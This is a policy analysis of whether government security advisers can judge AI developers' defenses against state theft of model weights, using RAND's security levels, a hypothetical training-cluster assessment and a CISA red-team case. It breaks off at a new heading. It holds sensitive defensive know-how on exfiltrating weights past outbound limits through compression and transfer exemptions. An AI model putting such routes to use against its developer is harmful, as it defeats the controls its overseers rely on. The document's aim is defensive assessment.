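# Whether government security advisers can assess defenses against nation-state theft of AI model weights

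## Model weights, state theft and what a security assessment can show

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by running enormous amounts of data through specialized chips and adjusting the numbers until the model performs well. The weights are stored in files, which total terabytes for the most capable models, and anyone who copies the files can run the model. Companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

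Foreign intelligence services have good reasons to want AI model weights. Governments employ protective security advisers who visit private firms, survey their sites and recommend improvements, but cannot require them. Most of their advice concerns common cyberattacks and physical hazards. It is much less clear whether these advisers, or any other public body, could judge how well an AI company would withstand one of the world's best intelligence services.

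### Why a copy is worth stealing

Model weights are attractive to steal because a model is expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Generating a thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words, with a finished model cost less than half a cent. All of these prices are historical. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that a thief would save at least hundreds of millions of dollars, before counting talent and infrastructure. The thief would still need chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND thought the architecture was harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might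 be able to infer it from them. The developer also could not monitor a stolen copy or enforce its restrictions on use.

Money is only part of the motive for stealing model weights. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, described China's incentives as mixed. Beijing blocks American AI services and has discouraged purchases of American chips, and Chinese developers compete on reach and low cost more than on having the most capable model. But leading models had begun to give an advantage in finding software flaws, and Anthropic was then withholding its Mythos model from general release, so a state that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it. Leaks have also happened without a spy service's involvement. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable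 models of its day.

Distillation is different from stealing weights, though news reports often confuse the two. A competitor sends a model many questions through its ordinary online service, collects the answers and trains a new model to imitate them. The imitation may be good, but the weights never leave the developer's servers, and the competitor still has to pay for training. Lohn noted that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic had all accused China of distillation, and that it is uncertain whether American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbids it. US security agencies issued an advisory on the practice in September 2026. Developers defend against distillation by looking for suspicious patterns of queries; guards, encryption and isolated networks don't help. RAND included distillation in its list of attacks because it counted mimicry as theft, but evidence that someone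 has distilled a model is little help in judging whether anyone could copy its weights.

### Five classes of attacker, five security levels

Most later argument about protecting weights uses terms from RAND's report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, six of them government national security staff, and compiled 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five classes by the resources available for a single operation. They also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), where each level is the protection needed to stop the attacker class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the definitions and extended the scheme from weights to research know-how.

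| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation | Examples of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, an outside review |
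| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | A few central copies, an elite outside red team, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people of varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network or purpose-built secure hardware, eight layers |

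The same intelligence service can appear in two rows, because the classes differ in how badly the service wants the target. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. An operation of the fifth class has ten times the staff and a hundred times the money. A company that has stopped a state's routine attempts has therefore learned little about whether it could stop a determined one.

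The definitions are also less firm at the higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most operations of its class, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community, because the measures include protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence material and tamperproof enclosures for which RAND recommended specialized guidance from government agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly thought that protecting research know-how might require outside help from the fourth level up. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since set out a plan for SL5 buildings that would run trained models under tight limits on connectivity and software.

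The scale has known weaknesses as a measuring tool. RAND called its benchmarks neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and warned that deciding which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter for judging defenses against foreign intelligence services. Their opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would already suffice against everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

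The scale also dates from 2024, and it measures attackers by their people and dollars. Lohn reported that a Chinese attacker had since combined about twenty AI models to run a series of attacks with ordinary tools. If software does part of the work, ten professionals may no longer be the right measure of a crime syndicate. In April 2026 Lohn still called a large boost to China's intrusion ability more hypothetical than realized, and nobody has replaced the scale with a better one. Press reports still used it in December 2026, when they placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

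### Checklists, design reviews and red teams

A defense assessment is a judgment of how well an organization would resist a stated attacker. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which by itself doesn't show how well anyone guards the weights. A pass on a defense assessment can mean very different things depending on how the assessor worked.

With a checklist, the assessor compares a company's controls with a written list, checking, for example, whether every login requires a second factor and whether the company screens new staff. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes one such American list, NIST SP 800-171, for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information, and its SL4 benchmark includes another, FedRAMP High, for cloud services used by federal agencies. Checklists are cheap, repeatable and easy to compare between firms. A pass proves that the listed controls existed when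 the assessor looked, but not that they work or that the list covered the route an attacker would take. An attacker who found a forgotten backup of the weights on a poorly guarded server could bypass every control around the main copy. Isolation is also easier to mark as done than to achieve. One expert told RAND that automated tests caught unintended communication about 300 times a year on classified networks that were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

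In a design review, specialists study the system's architecture, and preferably its code, to work out whether an attacker with given abilities could defeat it. Some of this work is arithmetic. In an example from RAND, a server that holds the weights can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. That is 0.35 percent of a one-terabyte model, well below RAND's suggested ceiling of 1 percent a year. But a thief may not need the whole file. Models often still perform decently with each weight stored in only four bits, and a fraction of the weights might be enough to be dangerous, so RAND advised treating the model's effective size as at most a tenth of its actual size. On that assumption, the same server could send out at least 3.5 percent of the model a year, which exceeds the ceiling.

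A favorable design review can show that the plan is sound against the attacks the reviewers considered, but not that the company built the system as planned. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that granted wider permissions than intended, an error a reviewer would be unlikely to find in a design diagram.

A red team attacks the working system with the owner's permission. RAND's requirements for such testing rise with the security level. At SL2, an accredited outside organization reviews the system and tries to penetrate it. At SL3, the company must hire an elite outside team, fund it well, and give it the design, the code and a set of employee credentials. At SL4, the team must also have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, and testers start inside the protected area and try to smuggle data out.

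Red teams give the most direct evidence available. If a team reaches the weights, the defense has failed, but if it doesn't, the company learns only that this team found no way through in the time and under the rules it was given. No client pays for a thousand people over several years, and no lawful tester extorts an employee or threatens a relative, as some states do. To compensate, RAND would give the testers a head start. They receive what a spy service would have to steal, they test each layer of defense as though the others had already failed, and the failure of one layer counts as a failure of the whole. This makes a pass more informative, but a claim of resistance to a top-tier state attacker will always be partly an inference from smaller tests.

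### What an assessor needs

Because these assessments rely so heavily on inference, the assessor's quality matters more than in ordinary security work. The assessor must know the attacker, understand machine-learning infrastructure, have access to the systems, and be independent enough to report bad news.

Few people know much about how states attack, because most of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also found that even some senior security professionals either do not know of certain tools or assume they are infeasible. Eight of the 38 attack methods RAND lists are probably beyond any attacker below the fourth class, so an adviser who has spent a career defending against criminals may never have encountered them. Professional background also affects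 judgment. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about costly physical measures, such as shielding rooms against stray electronic signals, some specialists from traditional cybersecurity doubted they were worth having, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential.

Machine-learning infrastructure means the chips, servers, networks, storage and software that developers use to train and run models. It differs from an ordinary corporate network in ways that affect the risk of theft. Popular debugging and research software gives its users full access to the weights. The standard programming frameworks depend on so much outside code that RAND doubted they would pass a strict review. In January 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read data, possibly including weights, that another had left in the chip's memory. The 400-kilobyte connection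 is a good test of whether a reviewer understands this infrastructure, because someone who knows networks but has never worked with compressed models would probably approve it.

Access limits what advisers with either kind of expertise can assess. Under RAND's standard for SL3, a red team can get any access or information it asks for if that lets it test another part of the system. A voluntary adviser sees only what the company chooses to show, and the company has some reason to be careful because a full description of its defenses would help a thief.

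RAND treats independence more briefly than its other conditions, mainly by requiring outside testers. But outsiders can also have reasons to be lenient. A contractor may hope for repeat business, and an agency that depends on voluntary cooperation may fear losing it. The companies are under pressure too. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) observes that competing developers may regard security as a costly delay. An assessor also needs someone to report to other than the company that failed the assessment.

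These conditions are hard to meet together. A developer's own security team has the access and knows the infrastructure, but it is assessing its own work. An intelligence officer may know the attacker well but may never have seen a training cluster.

### Advice as an alternative to rules

Whether government assessors are competent became a practical question because voluntary help is the usual alternative to mandated security. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the federal government a larger role in AI security, but its provisions for the AI industry are voluntary, according to the trade-press article *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. Think tanks have made similar proposals. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* urged the government to share its intelligence and long cybersecurity experience with AI companies. IAPS's *After Mythos*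 proposed that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US national security systems, extend its existing voluntary partnerships to frontier developers and the data centers that hold their weights.

Part of the case for this approach is the cost of strict rules, which could shut out small firms and slow American developers while foreign rivals carry on. Large companies also already have money, skilled staff and an interest in protecting their property. Critics reply that commercial incentives are not enough to make companies defend against a foreign state. An essay in War on the Rocks, *When the world's at stake* (2025), likened AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and argued that light-touch rules cannot protect them from Chinese espionage. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, similarly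 called the security of these laboratories a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. Lohn, too, favored mandatory standards for companies large enough to afford them.

Mitch and colleagues compared the options after studying security rules in other American industries and interviewing 17 people from government, AI companies and the security field. They rated self-regulation with government help low on security but high on limiting the burden on industry. They rated a legal mandate high on security but low on limiting that burden, and judged it the only option that could defend against nation-states. These are informed judgments about arrangements that do not yet exist, so they are limited evidence of how those arrangements would perform.

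Their mandate would rely on government audits, in-person inspections and independent penetration testing, all of which require people who can tell a strong defense from a weak one. A statute can force a company to give inspectors access, and perhaps help make them independent, but it can't give them knowledge of how a foreign intelligence service works or how a training cluster fits together. The shortage of qualified assessors therefore affects both camps. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a regulatory framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers and found its measurement methods and assessor institutions far less developed than its provisions for overriding state law. The institute concluded that most of what such a regime needs to function still has to be built, largely by government.

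## A sample assessment of one AI training cluster

A hypothetical developer has 600 employees and one leading model. The model has a trillion weights that take up one byte each, or 1 terabyte in total. The company trains its models on a cluster of chips in its own building and serves customers from a second cluster in another city. When demand is high, it also runs the model at a site it rents from a cloud provider. An assessor has to judge whether a top-tier state attacker could copy the weights from any of these three sites.

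The assessor would have no settled standard to work from. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes a lack of established standards for AI data center security. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on three candidates: a RAND standard for SL3, a supplement to existing federal controls for SL5, and a framework from CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of the SL5 supplement, published for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group. It lists security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former NSA cybersecurity director among its contributors.

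Four kinds of specialist might carry out the assessment. A site adviser surveys buildings, guards and entry procedures. An ordinary cyber assessor checks company networks against standards and common attacks. An intelligence operator has carried out or investigated state intrusions. A machine-learning infrastructure engineer has built or run similar clusters. No published standard assigns specialists to the questions in the table, so the matches are judgments based on the expertise needed to answer each one.

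| Question | Best placed to judge it | Who else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The building | Site adviser | Intelligence operator, for hidden devices |
| Staff who can read the weights | Cyber assessor | Infrastructure engineer, for indirect access |
| Stored copies and checkpoints | Infrastructure engineer | Cyber assessor, for office backups |
| Serving software | Infrastructure engineer | Intelligence operator, for unusual attacks |
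| Limits on outbound traffic | Infrastructure engineer | Cyber assessor, for overlooked connections |
| Chip firmware | Infrastructure engineer with hardware experience | Intelligence operator, for tampering |
| Confidential computing | Infrastructure engineer with hardware experience | Intelligence operator, for physical attacks |
| Suppliers | Cyber assessor | Intelligence operator, for secret warnings |
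| Electronic emanations | Intelligence operator | Site adviser, for the construction |
| Detection | Intelligence operator | Infrastructure engineer, for telling faults from intrusions |

### The building and the people in it

Under RAND's SL3 benchmark for physical security, every path from a public area to the machines has at least two locked or staffed entry points. At SL4, no single person or pair can reach the weights without further approval. At SL5, there are armed guards, and staff regularly (perhaps weekly) inspect every device on the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. A site adviser can judge the doors, guards and visitor logs, but would probably need help to recognize a replaced cable.

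The rented site is harder to assess because the cloud provider controls the building and may have other customers in it. RAND considers a cloud arrangement inadequate for SL4 unless the developer's hardware is at least in a separate room. The assessor must also find out how many rented sites there are. A disputed forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, inferred from Claude's availability in many cloud regions that its weights sit in many Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. If our developer had spread its model that widely, a visit to one building would cover only a small share of the sites holding the weights.

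Next the assessor asks how many people can read the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless this number is cut to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. The SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run their own code on the weights under an output limit, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

A cyber assessor can compare these numbers with the company's list of accounts, but the list may leave people out. Someone who can change the serving code or the security settings may be able to reach the weights without formal permission to read them. An infrastructure engineer would know which jobs give people that ability.

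Vetting is a weaker point. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of screening, with a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances and interviews with references for the most sensitive jobs. They call private vetting inherently limited and think companies may need the government's help. A cyber assessor can confirm that the interviews took place, but is unlikely to know whether a foreign intelligence service is pressuring an employee. Coworkers sometimes notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had seen worrying behavior before the arrest. It is therefore worth asking staff whether they know how to report a concern and whether anyone has done so.

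### Stored copies and the software that uses them

A training cluster regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that let it restart after a failure. If the developer's cluster saves one every six hours for three months, it produces about 360, and the last few may be nearly as valuable as the finished model. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows only a few central copies. It bars researchers from making extra ones and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new full copy.

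A cyber assessor can check the official inventory of copies of the weights, but finding copies missing from it takes someone who knows where training software leaves files. Guo and Tomlinson describe several layers of storage, from disks inside individual servers to huge shared stores, and a leftover checkpoint could be in any of them.

The serving software is a different problem because it must load the weights into the chips' memory to answer customers. Good protection restricts what the software can do with them, ideally to accepting and returning text. Thiergart and colleagues would put every system that touches the weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated zone that runs only tested and cryptographically signed code and has no interactive programming tools. RAND's SL4 benchmark adds a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code around the weights takes effect, giving several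 people time to object. RAND's 2026 design for highly secure serving sites also uses one-way data links and mathematically verified communication protocols.

To judge this software, an assessor has to read the code and know something about how models work. RAND warns that a function can gradually expose the weights without copying the file. A cyber assessor could confirm that two people had approved each change, but that would not show whether either of them understood the risk.

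### The limit on outbound traffic

The developer's 1-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it out in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. The weights are far larger than most things a company needs to send out, so a slow outbound connection hinders a thief more than ordinary work. A hard cap on outbound speed also works when nobody has noticed the intruder, which is why Thiergart and colleagues make it the last line of defense around the enclave.

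In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described an early version of such controls in use. It combined restrictions on outgoing data with systems that could block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expected its first implementation to be imperfect and aimed the measures mainly at attackers without state backing. Its experience shows that a large developer can run such controls, but not that they would stop an intelligence service.

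Suppose the company tells the assessor that its limit is 1 megabit a second. At that rate, copying out the full weights would take 93 days, so almost four complete copies could leave in a year, and a top-priority operation may last several years. RAND suggests that at SL4 all outgoing connections together should carry no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size in a year. For this model, that is 50 gigabytes, an average of about 13 kilobits a second. The company's limit is nearly 80 times higher. RAND also called for more research on the right threshold, and Thiergart and colleagues left the question open, so the assessor can't look up the answer.

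RAND's advice to treat a model as at most a tenth of its actual size also applies here, and following it shortens the 93 days to about nine. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimated that compression of 16 to 100 times could shorten the transfer from months to days, although the paper's main tests used small models.

A fixed cap on outbound data also needs to be checked against the size of the model. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave a completely isolated network. That is 600 gigabytes a year, which is more than half of this developer's uncompressed model. The benchmark also requires several people to review each transfer, and the storage devices must hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. For a model of this size, the reviewers matter more than the monthly cap.

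A limit on outbound data also has to allow for legitimate traffic. If the serving cluster sends a million customers ten pages of text each a day, at 500 words a page and six bytes a word, it sends out 30 gigabytes daily. This averages 2.8 megabits a second, so a limit of 1 megabit a second would cut customers off. In 33 days, the cluster would send out as much data as the weights contain. The training cluster has no customers and could operate under a much tighter limit, so a single limit for the whole company would make little sense.

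Developers have some ways to narrow the gap. Text compresses better than weights do, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests using this to set stricter limits without sending customers less text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every message that leaves a serving machine to an incoming request, and also checking the traffic itself. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

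Bulk transfers are the hardest part to assess. When training ends, the company has to move the full terabyte to the serving cluster and the rented site, and it can't wait three months. Thiergart and colleagues would send anything above the limit on encrypted physical media, but acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Many companies would prefer a faster connection. Guo and Tomlinson describe machines dedicated to moving data at high speed, and gateways that high-security sites can slow down. The assessor needs a list of every route exempt from the limit, the names of the people who can open it, and how long it stays open. A 10-gigabit-per-second exemption lasting 15 minutes is enough to transfer the whole file.

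A proper test would also establish what enforces the limit. At SL4, RAND wants hardware that physically cannot send data faster, because an intruder with administrator access could change a software setting. The assessor should add up the capacity of all the connections, including those for remote maintenance, and measure the actual rate with dummy data. An ordinary cyber assessor can do much of this measuring, but deciding whether the rate is low enough takes an engineer who knows how far models can be compressed and what traffic the clusters need.

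### Chips, suppliers and stray signals

Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip or server. It runs beneath the operating system, so malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson rank malicious firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centers, and highlight the small controller on each server that lets administrators restart and update the machine remotely.

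A well-protected chip accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. It can also prove to other machines which firmware it is running, a process called attestation. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the company test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the rest of the server can't read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. An infrastructure engineer with hardware experience could run these tests. The tests would not rule out a flaw that someone had built into the chip at the factory, which Thiergart and colleagues warn could bypass every other protection.

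Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, where even the server's operator should be unable to read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, and it is especially attractive at the rented site, where another company's staff run the servers. But products sold under that name vary in the protection they provide. RAND's conditions are that the protected area creates and keeps the encryption key, runs only audited and signed code, releases nothing except the model's answers, and resists physical attack.

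In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial chips fell short of SL5 requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection depended on the server's main processor, and vendors did not promise to stop physical attacks. They also saw no mechanism in current products to prevent an attacker from causing a leak by combining individually permitted operations. The company could truthfully answer yes on a checklist that covered only whether the rented site used confidential computing, even though someone with access to the machines remained a serious threat.

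A cyber assessor can answer much of the question about suppliers by checking inventories, contracts and the suppliers' own security. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as well protected as the developer. The assessor should count the cloud provider among these suppliers. Software adds many more. Guo and Tomlinson recall that in December 2022 a malicious component entered PyTorch, a widely used framework for training models. At SL5, RAND would accept only products built by the developer or recommended by an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. If an intelligence agency has secret evidence against a chip supplier, an assessor who cannot see it may approve the supplier in good faith.

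Electronic emanations are stray signals that equipment gives off through the air or along power lines. For SL4, RAND asks for fairly simple precautions, such as keeping untrusted devices out of the room and avoiding thin shared walls. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want shielded rooms and racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power, but have not settled whether the racks need to meet the full specification. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* includes protecting AI chips against this general kind of leak in its list of research areas that need more funding.

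A site adviser can see whether the company has installed the shielding. To judge whether it is good enough, the assessor needs measurements and some idea of what a foreign service could recover from a faint signal. An intelligence operator is the most likely of the four to have that knowledge. In the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief or site security manager certifies the secure rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

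### Detection

Finally, the assessment covers whether the company would notice a theft in time. At SL4, RAND calls for every communication from the protected area to match a small set of well-understood behaviors, for anything else to trigger an alarm, and for logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing. It also calls for a security team of about 100 people, which would be one in six of this developer's employees. At least ten of the team should have hands-on experience with capable state attackers.

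A cyber assessor can check that the logs exist and that someone answers the alarms. An intelligence operator is better placed to judge whether a patient foreign service would trigger them, but needs help understanding how a cluster normally behaves. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the security team must distinguish an intrusion from a constant stream of faults. To keep testing the cluster's isolation between visits, RAND suggests running software inside the protected area that continually tries to contact the internet. Planting a fake copy of the weights as a trap is more controversial, and many experts doubted that it works.

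How much the outbound limit helps also depends on detection. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance each day of noticing a theft, and the theft fails if the defender notices it before it is complete. If that chance is 1 percent (an illustrative figure), a 93-day theft succeeds 39 percent of the time and a nine-day theft 91 percent. A company that slows the traffic without improving its monitoring may get much less protection than it expects.

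### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the assessor reports no fatal flaw, meaning a weakness that would let a top-tier state attacker take the weights. What the company or a government should conclude depends on how common fatal flaws are and how often the assessor misses one. Nobody has measured either rate for AI companies, so the figures that follow are illustrative.

Suppose 80 of 100 sites like this one have a fatal flaw, and assessors never raise a false alarm. A strong assessor, who misses 10 percent of the flaws, gives clean reports to 8 flawed sites and the 20 sound ones, so 29 percent of the clean reports are wrong. A weak assessor, who misses 70 percent, gives clean reports to 56 flawed sites and the 20 sound ones, so 74 percent are wrong. A clean report from the weak assessor therefore lowers the chance of a flaw only slightly, from 80 percent to 74 percent.

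Even careful assessors can miss 70 percent of fatal flaws. In the table above, the site adviser and the ordinary cyber assessor are best placed to judge three of the ten questions. If fatal flaws were spread evenly over the ten, and the pair caught every flaw in their three and none elsewhere, they would miss 70 percent. Adding an infrastructure engineer who caught every flaw in the next five would cut the misses to 20 percent, and the chance that a cluster with a clean report has a fatal flaw to 44 percent. A second visit by the first pair would add almost nothing, because they would overlook the same things again.

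The result also depends on the starting assumption. If only half of the sites had a fatal flaw, the chance of one after a clean report would be 9 percent with the strong assessor and 41 percent with the weak one. Someone who already trusts the company will therefore find even a weak assessor's report reassuring, but mostly because of their existing trust.

The weak assessor still finds flaws at 24 of the original 80 flawed sites, and those companies can fix them. The visits are therefore useful as advice, but the clean reports for the other 76 sites are poor evidence that those sites could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

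## CISA's advisers and their site and network assessments

The site adviser and the ordinary cyber assessor in the sample assessment have close counterparts at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA advises civilian federal agencies and the owners of infrastructure such as power stations and water systems, and private companies can request its help. It also has a red team that once spent months inside a large federal agency's network, imitating a foreign state's hackers, so its advisers' work does not reflect the agency's full skill.

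### Site advisers and the facility survey

CISA calls its site staff Protective Security Advisors. An adviser may begin with an assist visit, which CISA's *Assist Visits* describes as coordination, outreach, training and education. The adviser explains why the facility matters to its industry and which CISA services it can use. A fuller survey often follows.

For the survey, the adviser works through a web-based assessment with the facility's managers. According to CISA's fact sheet, *Infrastructure Survey Tool* (2023), the assessment covers physical security, guards, security management, information sharing and dependencies, such as a site's reliance on outside electricity. The physical security questions cover parking, lighting and vehicle access, among other things. The company receives a written report with suggested fixes and a dashboard of weighted scores. The dashboard compares the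 site with similar ones and shows how much a given improvement would help. The fact sheet does not state how long a survey takes.

CISA's *DHS Site Assistance, Infrastructure Survey, and Vulnerability Assessments* lists the survey's relevant threat as "All hazards", which includes floods and accidents as well as attacks.

The hiring requirements fit that purpose. A Protective Security Advisor posting on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, closed on September 14, 2026. For the lower of its two grades, applicants needed at least a year of specialized experience that included analyzing physical security and resilience at critical infrastructure. The duties include supporting security at major public events and training on homemade bombs. CISA's careers page *Protective Security Advisors* calls for extensive knowledge of at least two fields of security administration, which can include cybersecurity,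 so some advisers may know networks well. But neither the duties nor the required experience mentions machine learning or foreign intelligence services.

### Cybersecurity advisers, scans and the Performance Goals

CISA's Cybersecurity Advisors do similar work for computer networks. The agency hires them as information security specialists, at the same grades as the site advisers. The first duty listed in an August 2026 USAJOBS posting for the job is building regional coalitions to share good practice. In another USAJOBS posting from that month, their supervisors' duties include protective visits, strategic risk assessments and defending systems "from known vulnerabilities". A known vulnerability is a software flaw that is already public, usually with a fix available. Top-tier state attackers also know of flaws that nobody else has found.

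A cybersecurity adviser's first visit is mostly a conversation about what the organization needs. The adviser can then survey the company's security program, including personnel, training and leadership. The resulting dashboard is for the company's exclusive use. CISA cannot publicly disclose the data, and no one may use it for regulation. These protections probably make companies more candid, but they also prevent a regulator from using the survey to decide whether an AI developer's defenses are adequate.

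CISA scans for vulnerabilities remotely. According to *CyHy Vulnerability Scanning*, a fact sheet on the service, a company submits a list of its internet-facing systems, and CISA checks them for flaws without trying to break in. CISA sends the company a weekly report. It rescans after 12 hours if it finds a critical flaw, but after seven days if it finds nothing. A flaw that became public the day after a clean scan could therefore go unreported for most of a week.

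CISA also publishes the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of practices it developed with NIST. CISA describes them as a minimum for all organizations, based on existing guidance and meant to protect against "the most common and impactful threats". They include dividing a network into segments, keeping an inventory of equipment and software, and rehearsing a response to an intrusion. A company can work through the goals on its own, so the exercise has no fixed length and no required training for an assessor.

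### What the advisers would find at an AI developer

The entries below cover the case where the hypothetical developer from the sample assessment asked CISA for all of these services. They are inferences from CISA's descriptions of the services.

| Service | Would probably find | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Facility survey | An unguarded entrance, careless visitor checks, reliance on one power supply | A replaced cable, stray electronic signals |
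| Cybersecurity survey | Untrained staff, unclear responsibility for security, a weak recovery plan | An engineer's indirect access to the weights |
| Vulnerability scanning | An unpatched public web server | A flaw that is not yet public, a forgotten checkpoint on an internal server |
| Performance Goals | A network without internal barriers, missing software records | Serving code that slowly exposes the weights, an outbound limit that is too high |

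The findings in the middle column are useful. A foreign intelligence service has little reason to use up a secret software flaw on a company that has left a public server unpatched. For a developer with poor basic security, a CISA visit could be the cheapest way to improve it.

But many of the ten questions in the sample assessment fall outside what CISA says these services examine. Its descriptions don't cover training checkpoints, chip firmware or confidential computing. An adviser might even count the developer's limit on outbound data as a strength, because nothing in the survey would lead them to compare that limit with the size of the model.

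The comparison with similar facilities could also mislead. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so the facilities used for comparison would probably be ordinary data centers. A developer could score better than almost all of them and still be far below RAND's fourth security level.

Backup advice meant to make a site more resilient could make theft easier. A good recovery plan normally keeps copies of important files in several places so that a fire or ransomware attack cannot destroy them all. That conflicts with RAND's limit on the number of central copies of the weights. The developer needs some backups, since losing the weights would mean paying for training again, but an adviser who considered only recovery could easily recommend too many.

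### The SILENTSHIELD exercise

CISA's red team is the best evidence that the agency can assess more than basic security. In its SILENTSHIELD assessments, the team imitates a state's hackers over a long period without warning the network's defenders, and then helps the defenders improve. CISA published a detailed account of one such assessment, which it conducted in 2023 on a large, unnamed civilian federal agency. The assessment lasted about eight months, including three that the team spent working with the defenders.

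The team first got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. CISA's team had a working attack about two weeks before one appeared in a popular public toolkit. The team found an old backup file on the server, cracked a weak password from it, and eventually took over the agency's whole group of machines running Solaris, a server operating system. The team could not move from there into the Windows network because it had no valid credentials.

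The team gained separate access to the agency's Windows network by sending an employee a phishing email. It then found a file of unencrypted passwords left by a former employee. The team used privileged accounts, two of which had passwords more than eight years old, to reach servers where administrators worked. There it stole an administrator's login session and obtained the credentials for the entire Windows domain. The agency's most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection. The team also got into a partner's network through the agency's connections to other federal organizations, a route that CISA says regular audits rarely test.

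The team was inside for five months before it told the agency's security center about the exercise. Until then, the center had not asked whether any suspicious activity was part of a test, and did not appear to be investigating. Security software had quarantined several of the team's tools, but staff did not always review the alerts. A system administrator spent weeks looking into strange traffic without the security center knowing. The team noticed this and moved its access elsewhere.

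Most of CISA's 16 findings concerned ordinary failures, such as poor separation between parts of the network, missing logs and technical staff scattered across teams. The assessed agency's defenders had grown used to the methods of their own internal red teams, and nearly all of their detection failed against a group that used different ones. After one of CISA's tools was discovered, the defenders wrote rules that caught several similar tools but none from the other six families in use.

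A bug in one of the team's tools sent a continuous stream of data across the network, 8 gigabytes in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it. That is about a sixth of what could leave in a year under RAND's fourth level for the hypothetical developer's 1-terabyte model. A thief who could compress the weights to a tenth of their size could take a whole copy in 13 such afternoons.

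### Could the red team test an AI developer?

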